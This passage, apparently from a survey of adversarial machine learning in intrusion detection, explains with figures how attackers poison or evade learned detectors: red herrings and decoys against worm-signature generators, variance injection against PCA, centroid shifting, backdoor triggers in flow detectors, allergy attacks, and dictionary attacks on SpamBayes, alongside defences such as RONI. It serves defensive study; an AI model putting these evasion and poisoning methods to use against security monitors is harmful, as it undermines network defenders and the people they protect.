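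Short texts were the most vulnerable, probably because one added word changes a 20-word review much more than a 200-word one. Training the WDR detector on altered texts barely helped. Its accuracy against a new attack on Rotten Tomatoes reviews rose from 11% to 16% with one classifier and from 3% to 12% with another.

Rusert got better results from a simpler defence that let the classifier's confidence influence the final decision. Attacks on a classifier tend to lower its confidence, whereas RedHerring leaves it high. With a cut-off of about 0.9, the FGWS detector correctly handled 83% of RedHerring texts from AG News, up from 35%, but it caught 89% of texts from an ordinary synonym attack, down from 97%. Rusert did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might look for words that lower the classifier's confidence without changing its label.

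Rusert showed three annotators 120 texts with the labels from both models and asked whether an attack was taking place. The majority agreed with the detector on 87% of untouched texts, 67% of texts from the synonym attack and 41% of RedHerring texts. This suggests that the detector's flags on RedHerring texts look wrong to people, though the annotators agreed with one another only moderately. It doesn't show that moderators would stop trusting the detector over weeks of work.

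The flags are false only if the detector's task is to recognise attempts to fool the classifier. Rusert defines the task as recognising text that an adversarial method has modified, and RedHerring is such a method, so by that definition every flag is literally correct. A moderator who understood this might reasonably conclude that someone was interfering with the site.

The hate speech example is also harder to carry out than it sounds. In the arrangement Rusert describes, the site may reject a post as soon as the classifier labels it hate speech, and send only the remaining posts to the attack detector. Recognised hate speech would then never reach the moderator falsely flagged as an attack. The attacker would have to send acceptable posts instead, which is easy enough, and would not have to alter anyone else's. As with other look-alikes, the attack is worthwhile because a person has to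 read each flag.

### Are these attacks rare because others are easier?

Barreno and colleagues suspected in 2010 that run-time availability attacks on learning components were rare because attackers had easier ways to deny service. This explanation depends on the attacks being rare, the attacker wanting to deny service, and other methods being easier.

The claim about frequency rested on published research, and the only work that Barreno and colleagues listed in this category was a 2006 study of denial-of-service attacks in general. Researchers have since tested false alarm attacks on vehicle networks and text filters, but experiments don't show how often anyone attacks a working system this way. Incident records may not show it either, because an analyst who finds that an alert was false normally closes it and has little reason to ask whether someone caused it on purpose. If signature detectors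 count, people were already building software to cause false alarms in 2001.

Not every attacker who causes false alarms wants to deny service. Someone who forges an attack to blame another organisation wants a false accusation, which flooding a server would not produce. Rusert's attacker wants moderators to lose confidence in a detector. For goals like these, it doesn't matter how easily the attacker could have taken the website offline.

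Causing false alarms is a worse way to deny service than other methods when the detector only sends alerts to analysts. A false alarm then does not directly deny service to anyone, whereas a flood of traffic might. It is also a worse method for an attacker who can alter the victim's packets in transit, since that attacker can simply drop them.

Automatic blocking is the main case in which forged alerts can serve an attacker better than a flood. If a system blocks an address for 24 hours after a single alert, an attacker who can forge the victim's address needs only one successful forgery a day to keep the victim out permanently, while a flood has to continue for as long as the outage is meant to last. Forged alerts can also shut out a single customer of a web store, whereas a flood shuts out all of them, including any the attacker would rather not disturb. Because the store keeps running,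 its owner may not notice anything wrong.

Barreno and colleagues raised this scenario themselves, as a hypothetical. It doesn't strictly contradict them, because the fault lies in the blocking rule and not in the learned function. But a defender who reads the 2010 explanation as a reason not to worry about false alarms would still be mistaken, because most organisations in Lemon's survey had automated at least part of their response, and that part may well include blocking.

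### Limits on automatic blocking

A defender can counter forged addresses by checking the source before blocking it. Most web traffic uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which begins with a handshake. The visitor's computer requests a connection, the server sends a reply containing a number to the visitor's stated address, and the visitor must acknowledge that number. An attacker who forged the address never receives the reply, so they normally cannot complete the handshake. Patton and colleagues proposed that detectors check for a completed handshake before trusting a suspicious packet. They also suggested placing sensors on both sides of the company's firewall, because a packet that really came from inside would pass the inner sensor first.

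Waiting for a completed handshake before blocking a sender protects well against forged TCP connections, but less well against other false alarms. Some protocols, such as UDP, have no handshake. Some attacks, including many scans and floods, never complete one, so a system that waits for a handshake will not block them. The check also does nothing against a sender who uses a real address. The mailing-list post *Re: IDS Testing tool* (Mutz, 2004) described a test tool that turned Snort rules into packets and could also establish TCP sessions. Its fake attacks would pass a handshake check, though they could not easily carry someone else's address. Planted content passes too, because the customer who loads the page did open the connection. On a CAN network, there is no sender address to verify.

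Patton and colleagues also proposed randomly varying how a detector matches its signatures, so that an attacker who knew the rules could no longer be sure of causing an alarm. They acknowledged that some signatures can be matched in only one way and that attackers would adapt. For a learned detector, the equivalent might be to switch between several models, but an input that closely copies a known intrusion would probably set off all of them.

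A defender can also reduce the harm from each false alarm by blocking less. If the system ends only the suspicious connection instead of blocking the source address, a forged connection doesn't interrupt the victim's own connections. But a real intruder can then try again immediately.

Blocks that expire limit the harm from forged alerts, but they also do less to stop real intruders. To keep a customer out all day, an attacker has to forge 144 alerts if each block lasts 10 minutes, but only one if it lasts 24 hours, and someone is more likely to notice 144 alerts about the same customer. However, the intruder who needed 22 attempts in the earlier example could wait out a 10-minute block after each failure and finish in about three and a half hours. With 24-hour blocks, it would take three weeks, unless the intruder could switch to a new address each time. Some defenders might lengthen the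 block after each new alert, which slows a persistent intruder but also lets anyone who forges a victim's address keep the victim out longer with the same effort.

Finally, the defender can list addresses that the system must never block without a person's approval, such as those of large customers, payment services and the company's own essential machines. This is stricter than the 29% threshold calculated earlier for a large customer, because it rules out automatic blocking at any level of detector confidence. The list stops forged alerts from cutting off the customers whose loss would cost the most, but smaller customers remain exposed. It also makes the protected machines more attractive to intruders, because someone who breaks into a large customer's computer can attack the company from an address that won't be blocked until an analyst has read the alerts.

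## Causing misses through the training data

An intruder who can influence a detector's training data may get an intrusion through with little or no disguise. The intruder sends traffic that trains the detector to use a rule the later intrusion won't trigger, waits for the defender to install the retrained detector, and then intrudes.

The attacker chooses preparatory traffic to suit the detector's training data. If the detector learns from hostile examples, the attacker tries to make its description of an intrusion too narrow. If it learns from normal traffic, the attacker tries to widen the range it accepts as normal.

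### Red herrings in worm signatures

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, often faster than people can write signatures for it. Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), attacked Polygraph, a system they had published a year earlier to write such signatures automatically. Polygraph was meant for worms that change most of their bytes with every copy but must keep some byte strings the same for the break-in to work. Its simplest learner keeps every string that appears in all the copies the defender has captured, then flags any traffic that contains all of those strings.

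The attack adds strings that do nothing, called red herrings, to some copies of the worm. Suppose the red herrings are A, B and C, and the defender captures one copy with A and B and another with B and C. B appears in both, so the signature requires B as well as the strings that the worm needs, and the detector misses any later copy without B.

In the randomised version of the attack, the worm has *α* red herrings, and each copy includes each of them with probability *p*. Let *s* be the number of copies that the defender has captured (not a detector's score, as in earlier formulas). The miss rate follows in three steps:

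1. A given red herring appears in all *s* captured copies with probability *p*ˢ.
2. On average, *α* × *p*ˢ red herrings therefore end up in the signature.
3. A new copy contains all of those with probability *p*^(*α* × *p*ˢ), and the detector flags it only if it does.

The expected miss rate is therefore:

*F*(*s*) = 1 − *p*^(*α* × *p*ˢ)

The third step treats the average number of red herrings as if it were the exact number, but this makes very little difference here.

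If *p* is low, few red herrings appear in all the captured copies, so few enter the signature. If *p* is almost 1, nearly all of them enter the signature, but nearly every new copy contains them too. The miss rate is highest where *p*ˢ × ln *p* is lowest. The derivative of that expression is *p*^(*s* − 1) × (*s* × ln *p* + 1), which is zero when ln *p* = −1/*s*, so the attacker's best choice is *p* = *e*^(−1/*s*).

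This depends on *s*, so the attacker has to decide in advance when the misses matter most. With 400 red herrings and *p* set for 100 captured copies (about 0.99), the formula gives:

| Copies captured | Red herrings in the signature, on average | New copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 362 | 97% |
| 100 | 147 | 77% |
| 200 | 54 | 42% |
| 300 | 20 | 18% |
| 500 | 3 | 3% |

Each captured copy can remove red herrings from the signature but never add any, so the signature keeps improving and the attack only delays detection. An attacker who wants a longer delay can set *p* for 500 copies instead, which raises the miss rate at 500 copies from 3% to about 25% but lowers it at 100 copies from 77% to 48%.

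Newsome and colleagues built such a worm from a real exploit against a web server and tested each signature on 1,000 new copies. The measured miss rates agreed with the formula.

Delaying the learner can be enough to let a worm spread widely. The researchers modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with 1,000 monitored addresses capturing copies for the learner. The worm chooses addresses at random, so it reaches roughly 1,000 vulnerable machines for every copy that the monitors capture. They assumed that Polygraph needs five copies when the worm uses no red herrings, by which time the worm has infected about 5,000 machines, or 0.5%. With randomised red herrings and *p* at 0.999, it infected 30.5%.

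A second version did slightly better, at 33%. Every copy starts with all 400 red herrings, and the worm drops one each time the defender issues a new signature. That signature then misses every new copy until the monitors capture one without the dropped string. This version is harder to carry out because the worm must detect when a new signature is in use. The model otherwise favours the defender by assuming that every new signature reaches all machines instantly.

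All the training labels in these experiments were correct. Every captured copy was a real worm and was labelled as one. Careful labelling doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker only has to choose what else a malicious example contains.

### Learners that ignore red herrings

Polygraph also had a learner that gives each string a score and adds up the scores. It uses harmless traffic to set a threshold that few harmless connections exceed. Red herrings raise the worm's score during training, but they don't change the threshold as long as they never occur in harmless traffic. When the worm drops them, its score falls to what it would have been without them, and the detector still catches it.

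This protection comes from how the defender sets the threshold. A defender might prefer the highest threshold that still catches every worm in the training data, because it keeps false alarms to a minimum. But then the red herrings raise the threshold, and the worm passes beneath it as soon as it drops one. (The scoring learner is also open to a different attack, the correlated outlier attack, which forces the defender to choose between misses and false alarms.)

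Hamsa, a later system by other researchers, stops adding strings to a signature once the signature causes few enough false alarms on harmless traffic, which leaves most red herrings out. With 400 red herrings and *p* at 0.995, Hamsa missed 5% of new copies after capturing 100, while Polygraph missed 70%.

Newsome and colleagues thought it more promising to watch a vulnerable program while the worm takes it over and record which bytes cause the break-in. A string that has no effect on the program then never enters the signature. But the defender has to run the vulnerable software at each monitoring point, which is harder than recording traffic at the edge of a network. The researchers also suggested using learning algorithms with a proven limit on how many mistakes they make before reaching an accurate rule.

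### Decoys that pass for intrusions

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues describe a different attack on Polygraph, one that does depend on wrong labels, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006). The worm sends a decoy along with each copy of itself. The decoy shares some random strings with that one copy but lacks the strings needed for the break-in, so it can't infect anything.

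The attack works if the defender's collection method accepts the decoy as a worm. Many methods at the time would have accepted it. Some defenders set up bait machines, called honeypots, and treated everything sent to them as hostile. Others treated all traffic from an address as hostile once that address had scanned their network. Either method would collect the decoy along with the worm.

Polygraph's designers expected some harmless traffic among the hostile examples, so the system groups similar examples and then writes a signature for each group. It gives priority to groups whose shared strings are rarest in harmless traffic. The decoys exploit this rule because a worm copy and its own decoy share long random strings that almost never occur elsewhere, whereas two worm copies share only the few short strings needed for the break-in. Polygraph therefore tends to pair each copy with its decoy,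 and the resulting signature describes strings that no other copy contains.

The researchers rebuilt Polygraph from its published description and simulated two sets of attacks, with 45 and 20 runs. With one decoy per worm copy, the two learners that look for shared strings failed to produce a useful signature in 40% to 73% of runs. With two decoys, they failed in 73% to 95%. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate 80% noise in its hostile examples. One decoy per copy amounts to only 50% noise, but the attackers designed that noise to mislead the grouping step.

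An accurate labeller would defeat the decoys, because a decoy does not infect the test machine that receives it. Newsome and colleagues make this point when they call their own attack more severe. Perdisci and colleagues reply that such tests work mainly for worms that attack applications rather than the operating system. They add that an attacker can combine the two methods by putting red herrings in the worm, in case Polygraph produces a useful signature despite the decoys.

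### Shifting what counts as normal

An anomaly detector is trained without hostile examples that an attacker could corrupt, so the attacker has to change its model of normal traffic. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between distant sites. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. It treats variation along those directions as normal and raises an alert when a measurement lies too far from them.

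In a hypothetical network with two links, A and B, traffic on both links always rises and falls by the same amount. On a graph of A against B, the readings form a line at 45 degrees, and a flood that adds 100 units to link A alone lands about 71 units from that line. An attacker then spends a week adding junk traffic to link A that varies as much as its ordinary traffic, but independently of it. The direction of greatest variation tilts to about 32 degrees, and the same flood lands only about 53 units from the new line. A detector with a threshold of 60 units would now miss it.

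The experiment used measurements from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The attacker controls one site and plans to send a denial-of-service flood along one route. During the week before, the attacker adds junk traffic to that route, and the defender then retrains on that week's data.

| Junk traffic added | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% on average, for one week | 8% |
| 10% on average, for one week | 24% |
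| 5% more each week, for three weeks | 50% |

The last row is a "boiling frog" attack, a form of the slow escalation that Scarfone and Mell had warned about a year earlier. In the one-week attacks, adding more junk traffic when the link was already busy worked better than adding it at random times. But to do this the attacker has to know how busy the link is, which is easy only from inside the network.

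Using more principal components did not help the defender. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed a defence that replaces PCA with a more robust way of estimating the normal pattern. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, and a few extreme readings can change these a great deal. Robust methods limit that influence, much as a median does. For example, the readings 10, 10, 11, 12 and 12 have an average and a median of 11. If an attacker changes the last reading to 100, the average rises to 28.6 but the median stays at 11. The robust detector resisted the poisoning and raised significantly fewer false alarms than the original when both were trained on poisoned data.

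### How far an attacker can move a centroid

Kloft and Laskov worked out the most that any attack could achieve against a very simple anomaly detector, whereas experiments show only what particular attacks achieved. The detector averages its training examples to find a central point, the centroid, and raises an alert for any input farther from it than a fixed radius. It updates the centroid with every input that it accepts.

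The attacker wants the detector to accept an intrusion that lies outside the radius. The fastest way is to send inputs that lie exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the intrusion. The detector accepts each one, and the centroid moves a little closer to the intrusion.

How much each input moves the centroid depends on how much the detector remembers. If it remembers everything, each new input counts for less than the one before, and after *i* inputs the centroid has moved at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii, where *n* is the number of original training examples. If it keeps a fixed window of *n* examples, every input counts equally, and the centroid can move *i*/*n* radii. With 1,000 examples, the attacker needs about this many inputs:

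| Distance to move the centroid | Detector remembers everything | Fixed window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 200 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Unlimited memory makes a distant intrusion very hard to hide, but it also prevents the detector from adapting to legitimate changes. It may offer little extra protection in practice. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 types of web attack against a detector trained on real web requests, and all of them lay within 0.18 radii of the boundary. At that distance, an attacker needs almost the same effort against either kind of memory.

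These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic that the detector learns from. In reality, ordinary traffic keeps pulling the centroid back. Let *ν* be the attacker's share of the training traffic and *D* the distance that the centroid has moved, in radii. Each of the attacker's inputs pushes the centroid forward by 1/*n*, and each ordinary input pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two effects balance when *ν* = (1 − *ν*) × *D*, so the centroid moves on average no farther than:

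*D* = *ν* / (1 − *ν*)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centroid by at most about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. To hide one of the 20 web attacks, an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of an attack that should have required 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

Whether those shares are realistic depends on the site. At the example network's traffic volume, they would amount to roughly 5,500 to 15,200 connections a day, which a single computer could easily send, though someone might notice. On a very busy website, reaching the same share could be expensive. A defender could cap how many training examples come from any one source, but an attacker with many addresses could get around it.

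The bounds apply only to this detector and assume that ordinary traffic doesn't drift. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, extends the approach to three common anomaly detectors, including the one-class support vector machine. It estimates the minimum number of planted examples an attacker would need against each one and compares the estimates with the numbers needed on standard test data.

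### False alarms that expose the poisoning

The balance between the attacker's inputs and ordinary traffic holds only while the detector accepts all ordinary traffic. But as the centroid moves towards the intrusion, it moves away from some harmless inputs on the other side. Once these fall outside the radius, the detector flags them and no longer learns from them, so they stop pulling the centroid back. The attack then speeds up, but it also causes false alarms.

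Kloft and Laskov turn these false alarms into a defence. The defender sets a maximum false positive rate, *α* (not the number of red herrings). If the detector exceeds it, the defender restores an earlier, safe centroid and switches off the updates. An attacker who wants misses therefore has to avoid causing false alarms, and on average can move the centroid no farther than:

*D* = (*ν* + *α* × (1 − *ν*)) / ((1 − *ν*) × (1 − *α*))

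If no false alarms are allowed, this gives the same limit as before. If the attacker controls 5% of the traffic and the maximum false positive rate is 0.5%, the limit rises from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, which is about the distance of the easiest of the 20 web attacks. The detector's normal false positive rate was 0.1%, but the researchers set the maximum at 0.5% because a lower one might have stopped the updates too often.

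The defender needs a reliable estimate of the false positive rate before the poisoned traffic takes effect. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to make that estimate. In their experiments, they tested the updated detector on a separate set of harmless requests. A defender who keeps such a set can run the same test after every update, without waiting for analysts to identify which live alerts are false. The test works only if the set includes the kind of harmless traffic that the attack causes the detector to flag.

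### Hidden triggers in flow-based detectors

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, affects a much narrower set of inputs than moving a centroid, which changes the verdict on a whole region. The attacker plants training examples that share an unusual feature value, and the detector learns to treat that value as a sign of harmless traffic. It still catches ordinary intrusions but misses any that carry the trigger.

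Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted such triggers in a neural network trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 features per flow. They then tried to remove them by "pruning" the network. This means finding the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger, setting their weights to zero, and training the network a little more on clean data. For password-guessing attacks, the share of triggered flows that got past the detector was:

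| Share of training data poisoned | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

In a training set of a million flows, 0.005% is only 50 flows. The paper's headline figure is lower, at 0.001%, but for password guessing the success rate at that level was only 28%. Results differed by feature and type of attack. Triggers that used timing, such as the longest gap between packets, generally needed less poisoning than those that used packet rates. Combining two features could make a trigger more effective. In one such test, the detector's accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97%, so a defender who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed the poisoning.

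Planting a trigger requires a share of the training data thousands of times smaller than moving a centroid does. This is probably because a centroid is an average over all the training data, so the attacker has to outweigh ordinary traffic. A neural network can learn a separate exception for a rare combination of values, and few other examples contradict it. Limiting how much of the training data any outsider can supply should therefore help against gradual shifting, but the limit would have to be extremely strict to stop a trigger.

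It is less clear how an outsider would plant a backdoor. Spelter and colleagues assume the attacker has limited control over the training data but don't explain who labels the poisoned flows. If the flows are intrusions labelled harmless, the attacker has to deceive the labeller or change the labels directly. An outsider could instead send harmless connections with the trigger's timing, which even a careful analyst would label harmless, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would work as well. Some triggers also used the timing of packets from the server, which an intruder controls only indirectly.

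Pruning removed most of the effect, except at a poisoning share of 0.005%, where 26% of triggered flows still passed. The researchers call this result anomalous and link it to the smallest share at which the trigger always worked. They give one figure for each share and don't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the 26% could be due to chance.

Pruning also requires the defender to know what the trigger is. To find it, Spelter and colleagues train a second network to imitate the detector, using a small set of trusted data. For each feature, they search for the smallest change that makes most hostile flows look harmless, and compare the results for the two networks. A large difference suggests that someone has tampered with that feature. They need the comparison because even a clean detector is very sensitive to some features.

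When the trigger was the flow's duration, this method ranked duration first by a wide margin. When the trigger was the total time between returning packets, the method ranked that feature second, slightly behind the rate of returning packets. The second result contradicts the researchers' statement that the poisoned feature consistently scored highest, though a defender who checked the first few features on the list would still have found the poisoned one.

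Both the imitation network and the retraining after pruning need data that the attacker has not touched. A defender who takes that data from the same recent traffic as the original training set may include some of the poisoned flows, and the trigger could still work afterward. Recordings from before the attack would be safer, but drift makes them less representative of current traffic.

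## Causing false alarms through the training data

An attacker who can add to a detector's training data can make it flag harmless traffic that the attacker never touches. The attacker puts features of harmless traffic into examples that the defender will label hostile. The detector learns to treat those features as signs of an intrusion and then flags any traffic that contains them.

Attackers usually can't alter other people's traffic, which is the main obstacle to causing false alarms at run time. Poisoning the training data removes this obstacle. If the merchant in the earlier example can train the competitor's detector to treat ordinary orders as hostile, the customers' own orders will set off the alerts.

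The attacker needs the planted examples to be labelled hostile. This is usually easier than getting an intrusion labelled harmless, because the attacker can behave badly and doesn't have to deceive the defender. This method requires a detector that learns from hostile examples. Against an anomaly detector, the attacker would have to shift the model of normal traffic until some harmless traffic falls outside it.

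### Allergy attacks on worm signatures

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how to turn a system that writes worm signatures against the network it protects. They called this an allergy attack, because the defence reacts to something harmless. One target was Autograph, which watches traffic entering a network and writes signatures without human help. Barreno and colleagues describe the attack in two phases that match the two stages of Autograph's learning:

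1. Autograph looks for infected machines by their behaviour, mainly scanning, which means contacting many addresses to see which ones respond. The attacker's machine scans the network, so Autograph treats it as infected.
2. Autograph then looks for patterns in the traffic from infected machines and writes rules to block them. The attacker's machine sends packets that resemble requests for the service the attacker wants to shut down, and Autograph writes a rule that blocks those requests.

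If the merchant's packets all request the competitor's order page, for instance, the new rule may block every request for that page. Unlike an attacker who forges a victim's address to get it blocked, the merchant can use his own address, so checking for a completed handshake does not stop him. Blocking his machine afterwards does not restore access to the page, because the rule applies to the content of a request, whoever sends it.

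The attack works because Autograph mislabels the second-phase packets. They are ordinary requests, and Autograph labels them hostile only because of what the same machine did earlier. Checking whether the traffic actually takes over a server, the method suggested against red herrings, would avoid this mistake. But Newsome and colleagues note that it slows the server considerably, which is why defenders want signatures that are quick to check.

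### Why stored normal traffic is a poor safeguard

Some researchers proposed a remedy that requires fewer resources. Before installing a new signature, the system compares it with a stored collection of normal traffic and discards it if it matches too much of that traffic. A signature that blocks an online shop's order page should match many orders in the collection and so be discarded.

Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, argue that the problem is more fundamental, because the check fails whenever normal traffic has certain characteristics that are common in real traffic. They devised two attacks that pass the check and tested them on Polygraph and Hamsa, the signature systems that red herrings had also targeted. The attacks blocked between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN.com, Amazon.com and Google.com. They also measured the damage with a method based on PageRank, which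 ranks web pages by the links between them, presumably because blocking a home page cuts off more visitors than blocking an obscure page.

Blocking 10% of harmless connections, the bottom of that range, would turn away about 10,000 a day on the example network. At $500 each, this would cost $5 million, ten times the cost of missing all ten intrusions.

Checking a signature against stored traffic can miss false alarms, partly because traffic changes over time. Newsome and colleagues observe that stored traffic may be too old to include content that is common today. If a news site publishes a page this morning, last month's recording contains no requests for it, so a signature that blocks the page passes the check.

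Fresher recordings create a different weakness. If an attacker sends traffic containing a worm's necessary strings before the outbreak, and the defender stores that traffic as harmless, the check will reject the correct signature for the worm. Polygraph therefore recommended a recording old enough to predate the attacker's knowledge of the vulnerability. This conflicts with the need for recent traffic to guard against an allergy attack.

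An attacker could also defeat the check by causing the system to generate many different signatures. The check has to tolerate a few matches, since even a good signature sometimes matches harmless traffic. Suppose it allows each signature to match up to 0.5% of stored requests. Twenty signatures that each block a different 0.5% would all pass, and together they would block 10%.

### Making the two classes inseparable

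Better labels would stop the simple allergy attack, but Newsome and colleagues also describe attacks that work when every label is correct. In an inseparability attack, the attacker puts features of harmless traffic into real intrusions so that no rule the learner can produce has both few false alarms and few misses. Their main example is the correlated outlier attack on Polygraph's scoring learner, which resisted red herrings.

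The learner computes a ratio for each string by dividing the share of hostile examples that contain it by the share of harmless examples that do. It keeps only strings with a ratio above 1. To score a connection, it multiplies the ratios of the kept strings it finds there, as if each string were independent evidence.

Suppose a worm needs certain strings to break in. Every copy of the worm contains them, as do one in 1,000 harmless connections, so their combined ratio is 1,000. The attacker finds ten other strings that always occur together in one ordinary kind of request, which makes up 5% of harmless traffic. The attacker adds three of the ten, chosen at random, to each copy of the worm.

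Each borrowed string then appears in 30% of worm copies and 5% of harmless connections, so its ratio is 6. The scores are:

- A worm copy has the necessary strings and three borrowed ones, so it scores 1,000 × 6³ = 216,000.
- An ordinary request of the chosen kind has all ten borrowed strings, so it scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

The harmless request looks far more hostile than the worm. The defender can move the threshold, but no position separates the two:

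| Threshold | Worm copies | Harmless requests of the chosen kind |
|---|---|---|
| Below 216,000 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Between 216,000 and 60 million | Missed | Flagged |
| Above 60 million | Missed | Passed |

The defender has to choose between flagging 5% of harmless traffic, which would be about 5,000 false alarms a day on the example network, and missing every copy of the worm. Polygraph's limit on false alarms in stored traffic settles this choice automatically. If that limit is 1%, the threshold rises above 60 million and the worm gets through. An attacker who would prefer false alarms can borrow strings from a kind of request that makes up only 0.5% of traffic. That is below the limit, so the signature blocks everyone who makes that kind of request for as long as it is in use.

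Unlike the red herring attack, this one doesn't weaken as the learner collects more examples, because every new copy of the worm gives the same ratios.

The learner is vulnerable because it treats the ten strings as independent. They always occur together in harmless traffic, so finding all ten provides little more evidence than finding one. A learner that considered combinations could learn that no worm copy contains all ten. Newsome and colleagues mention that such learners need much more training data, and they think some may be vulnerable too.

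### How well the attacker has to guess

The attacker can't see the defender's stored traffic, so has to estimate how common the borrowed strings are. If they are too common, their ratios are too low for the harmless request to overtake the worm. Let *n* be the number of borrowed strings, *k* the number in each worm copy, *h* the share of harmless traffic that contains a given borrowed string, and *w* the share that contains the worm's necessary strings. Each borrowed string has a ratio of *r* = (*k*/*n*)/*h*. The harmless request scores *r*ⁿ and the worm scores *r*ᵏ/*w*, so the harmless request scores higher when:

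*r*^(*n* − *k*) > 1/*w*

With *w* at 0.001, as in the example, this gives:

| Borrowed strings | Strings in each worm copy | How common the strings can be in harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Up to 4% |
| 10 | 3 | Up to 11% |
| 100 | 30 | Up to 27% |

An attacker with ten strings therefore has plenty of room for error. The attack still works if the strings occur in 10% of harmless traffic instead of 5%. A hundred strings would allow even more error, but the attacker would have to find a hundred that occur together in harmless traffic.

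Newsome and colleagues also consider an attacker who can get fake examples labelled hostile, as in the allergy attack. The fakes contain all the borrowed strings and none of the strings the worm needs, so they raise the ratios of the borrowed strings and lower the ratio of the necessary ones. If half the examples labelled hostile are fake, the ten strings can occur in up to about 27% of harmless traffic instead of 11%.

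A patient attacker could instead plant the strings in the stored harmless traffic before knowing which vulnerability the worm will use. Using an old recording doesn't prevent this, because the strings have nothing to do with the break-in. The attacker can control how common the strings are by inventing ones that nobody else uses. But if only the attacker's own connections contain them, the false alarms affect no one else. This version is useful mainly for causing misses, because the learner raises its threshold to avoid flagging traffic that no customer sends.

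### A spam filter as the measured case

The most thorough measurements of this kind of attack come from a spam filter, used here as a stand-in for an intrusion detector. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free program that learns from the words in each message. Barreno and colleagues reported further tests in 2010.

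SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Apart from an adjustment for words it has rarely seen, the score is:

Word score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

The program combines the scores of a message's most informative words into a single number. By default, it marks the message as spam if the number is above 0.9, as legitimate if it is 0.15 or less, and as "unsure" in between.

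In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam that contains a huge list of ordinary words. Suppose the training data has 500 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages, and the attacker adds ten of these:

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it, before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common word | 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| A rare name | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

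The rare name's score changes far more because the filter has little other evidence about it. Ordinary mail is full of names and terms that the filter has seen only a handful of times, which helps explain how a few messages can do so much damage.

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the body of each message but not its headers, and that the defender always correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam. These messages enter the training data if the defender retrains on all incoming mail or on a collection labeled by hand. Poisoning the training data is harder if the defender retrains only on the filter's mistakes, but the attacker may be able to design messages that the current filter misclassifies.

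The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 messages, based on e-mail from the energy company Enron with spam added. The researchers tested three word lists. The "optimal" attack includes every possible word, which no real attacker could do. The Usenet list has the 90,000 most common words from online discussion groups, and the Aspell list has the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary. With attack messages making up 1% of a training set of about 1,000, SpamBayes treated legitimate mail as follows:

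| Attack | Marked as legitimate | Marked as unsure | Marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Optimal | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list does more damage than the dictionary because it includes slang and misspellings that people use in real mail. Nelson and colleagues consider an "unsure" verdict on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a false alarm, since the user still has to look through the message. When both are counted, even the dictionary causes the filter to misclassify about a third of legitimate mail, and the user may well stop using it.

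The attack also raises the share of spam that the filter catches from 80% to at least 98%, because nearly everything now looks like spam. A defender who judged the filter only by this rate would think it had improved.

The 1% figure understates how much text the attacker sends. Nelson and colleagues point out that in a larger test, where attack messages made up 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Limiting message length would therefore make the attack harder, although an attacker could split the list over more messages.

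The SpamBayes results apply best to detectors that look for strings in the contents of traffic, as Polygraph does. A single message can contain every word in the dictionary, but a connection has only one duration and one packet count, so an attacker facing a detector that uses flow features would have to send many connections to cover the range of normal values. The SpamBayes figures don't show how many.

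### Blocking one message

The focused attack targets a particular message that the victim has not yet received. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client. The contractor sends the client spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. If bids follow a common template, the contractor can copy words from that too. Once the filter has trained on this spam, it may hide the real bid, and the client may never learn of it.

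The attacker doesn't need to guess every word. Under the word-score formula, adding spam that lacks a word lowers that word's score only slightly, by reducing the share of all spam that contains it. In the example, ten messages without the common word would lower its score from 0.091 to 0.089, whereas ten messages with it raise the score to 0.23. In one test, Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and chose 20 legitimate messages as targets. Guessing 30% of a target's words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets.

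The focused attack also has little effect on mail that shares few words with the target. Users would probably notice if a dictionary attack hid a third of their mail, but a single missing bid is easy to overlook.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests what each new message does to the filter before allowing it into the training data. In the 2010 version, the defender starts with about 1,000 messages that are already in the training set and proceeds as follows:

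1. Set aside 50 messages, half of them spam, for calibration.
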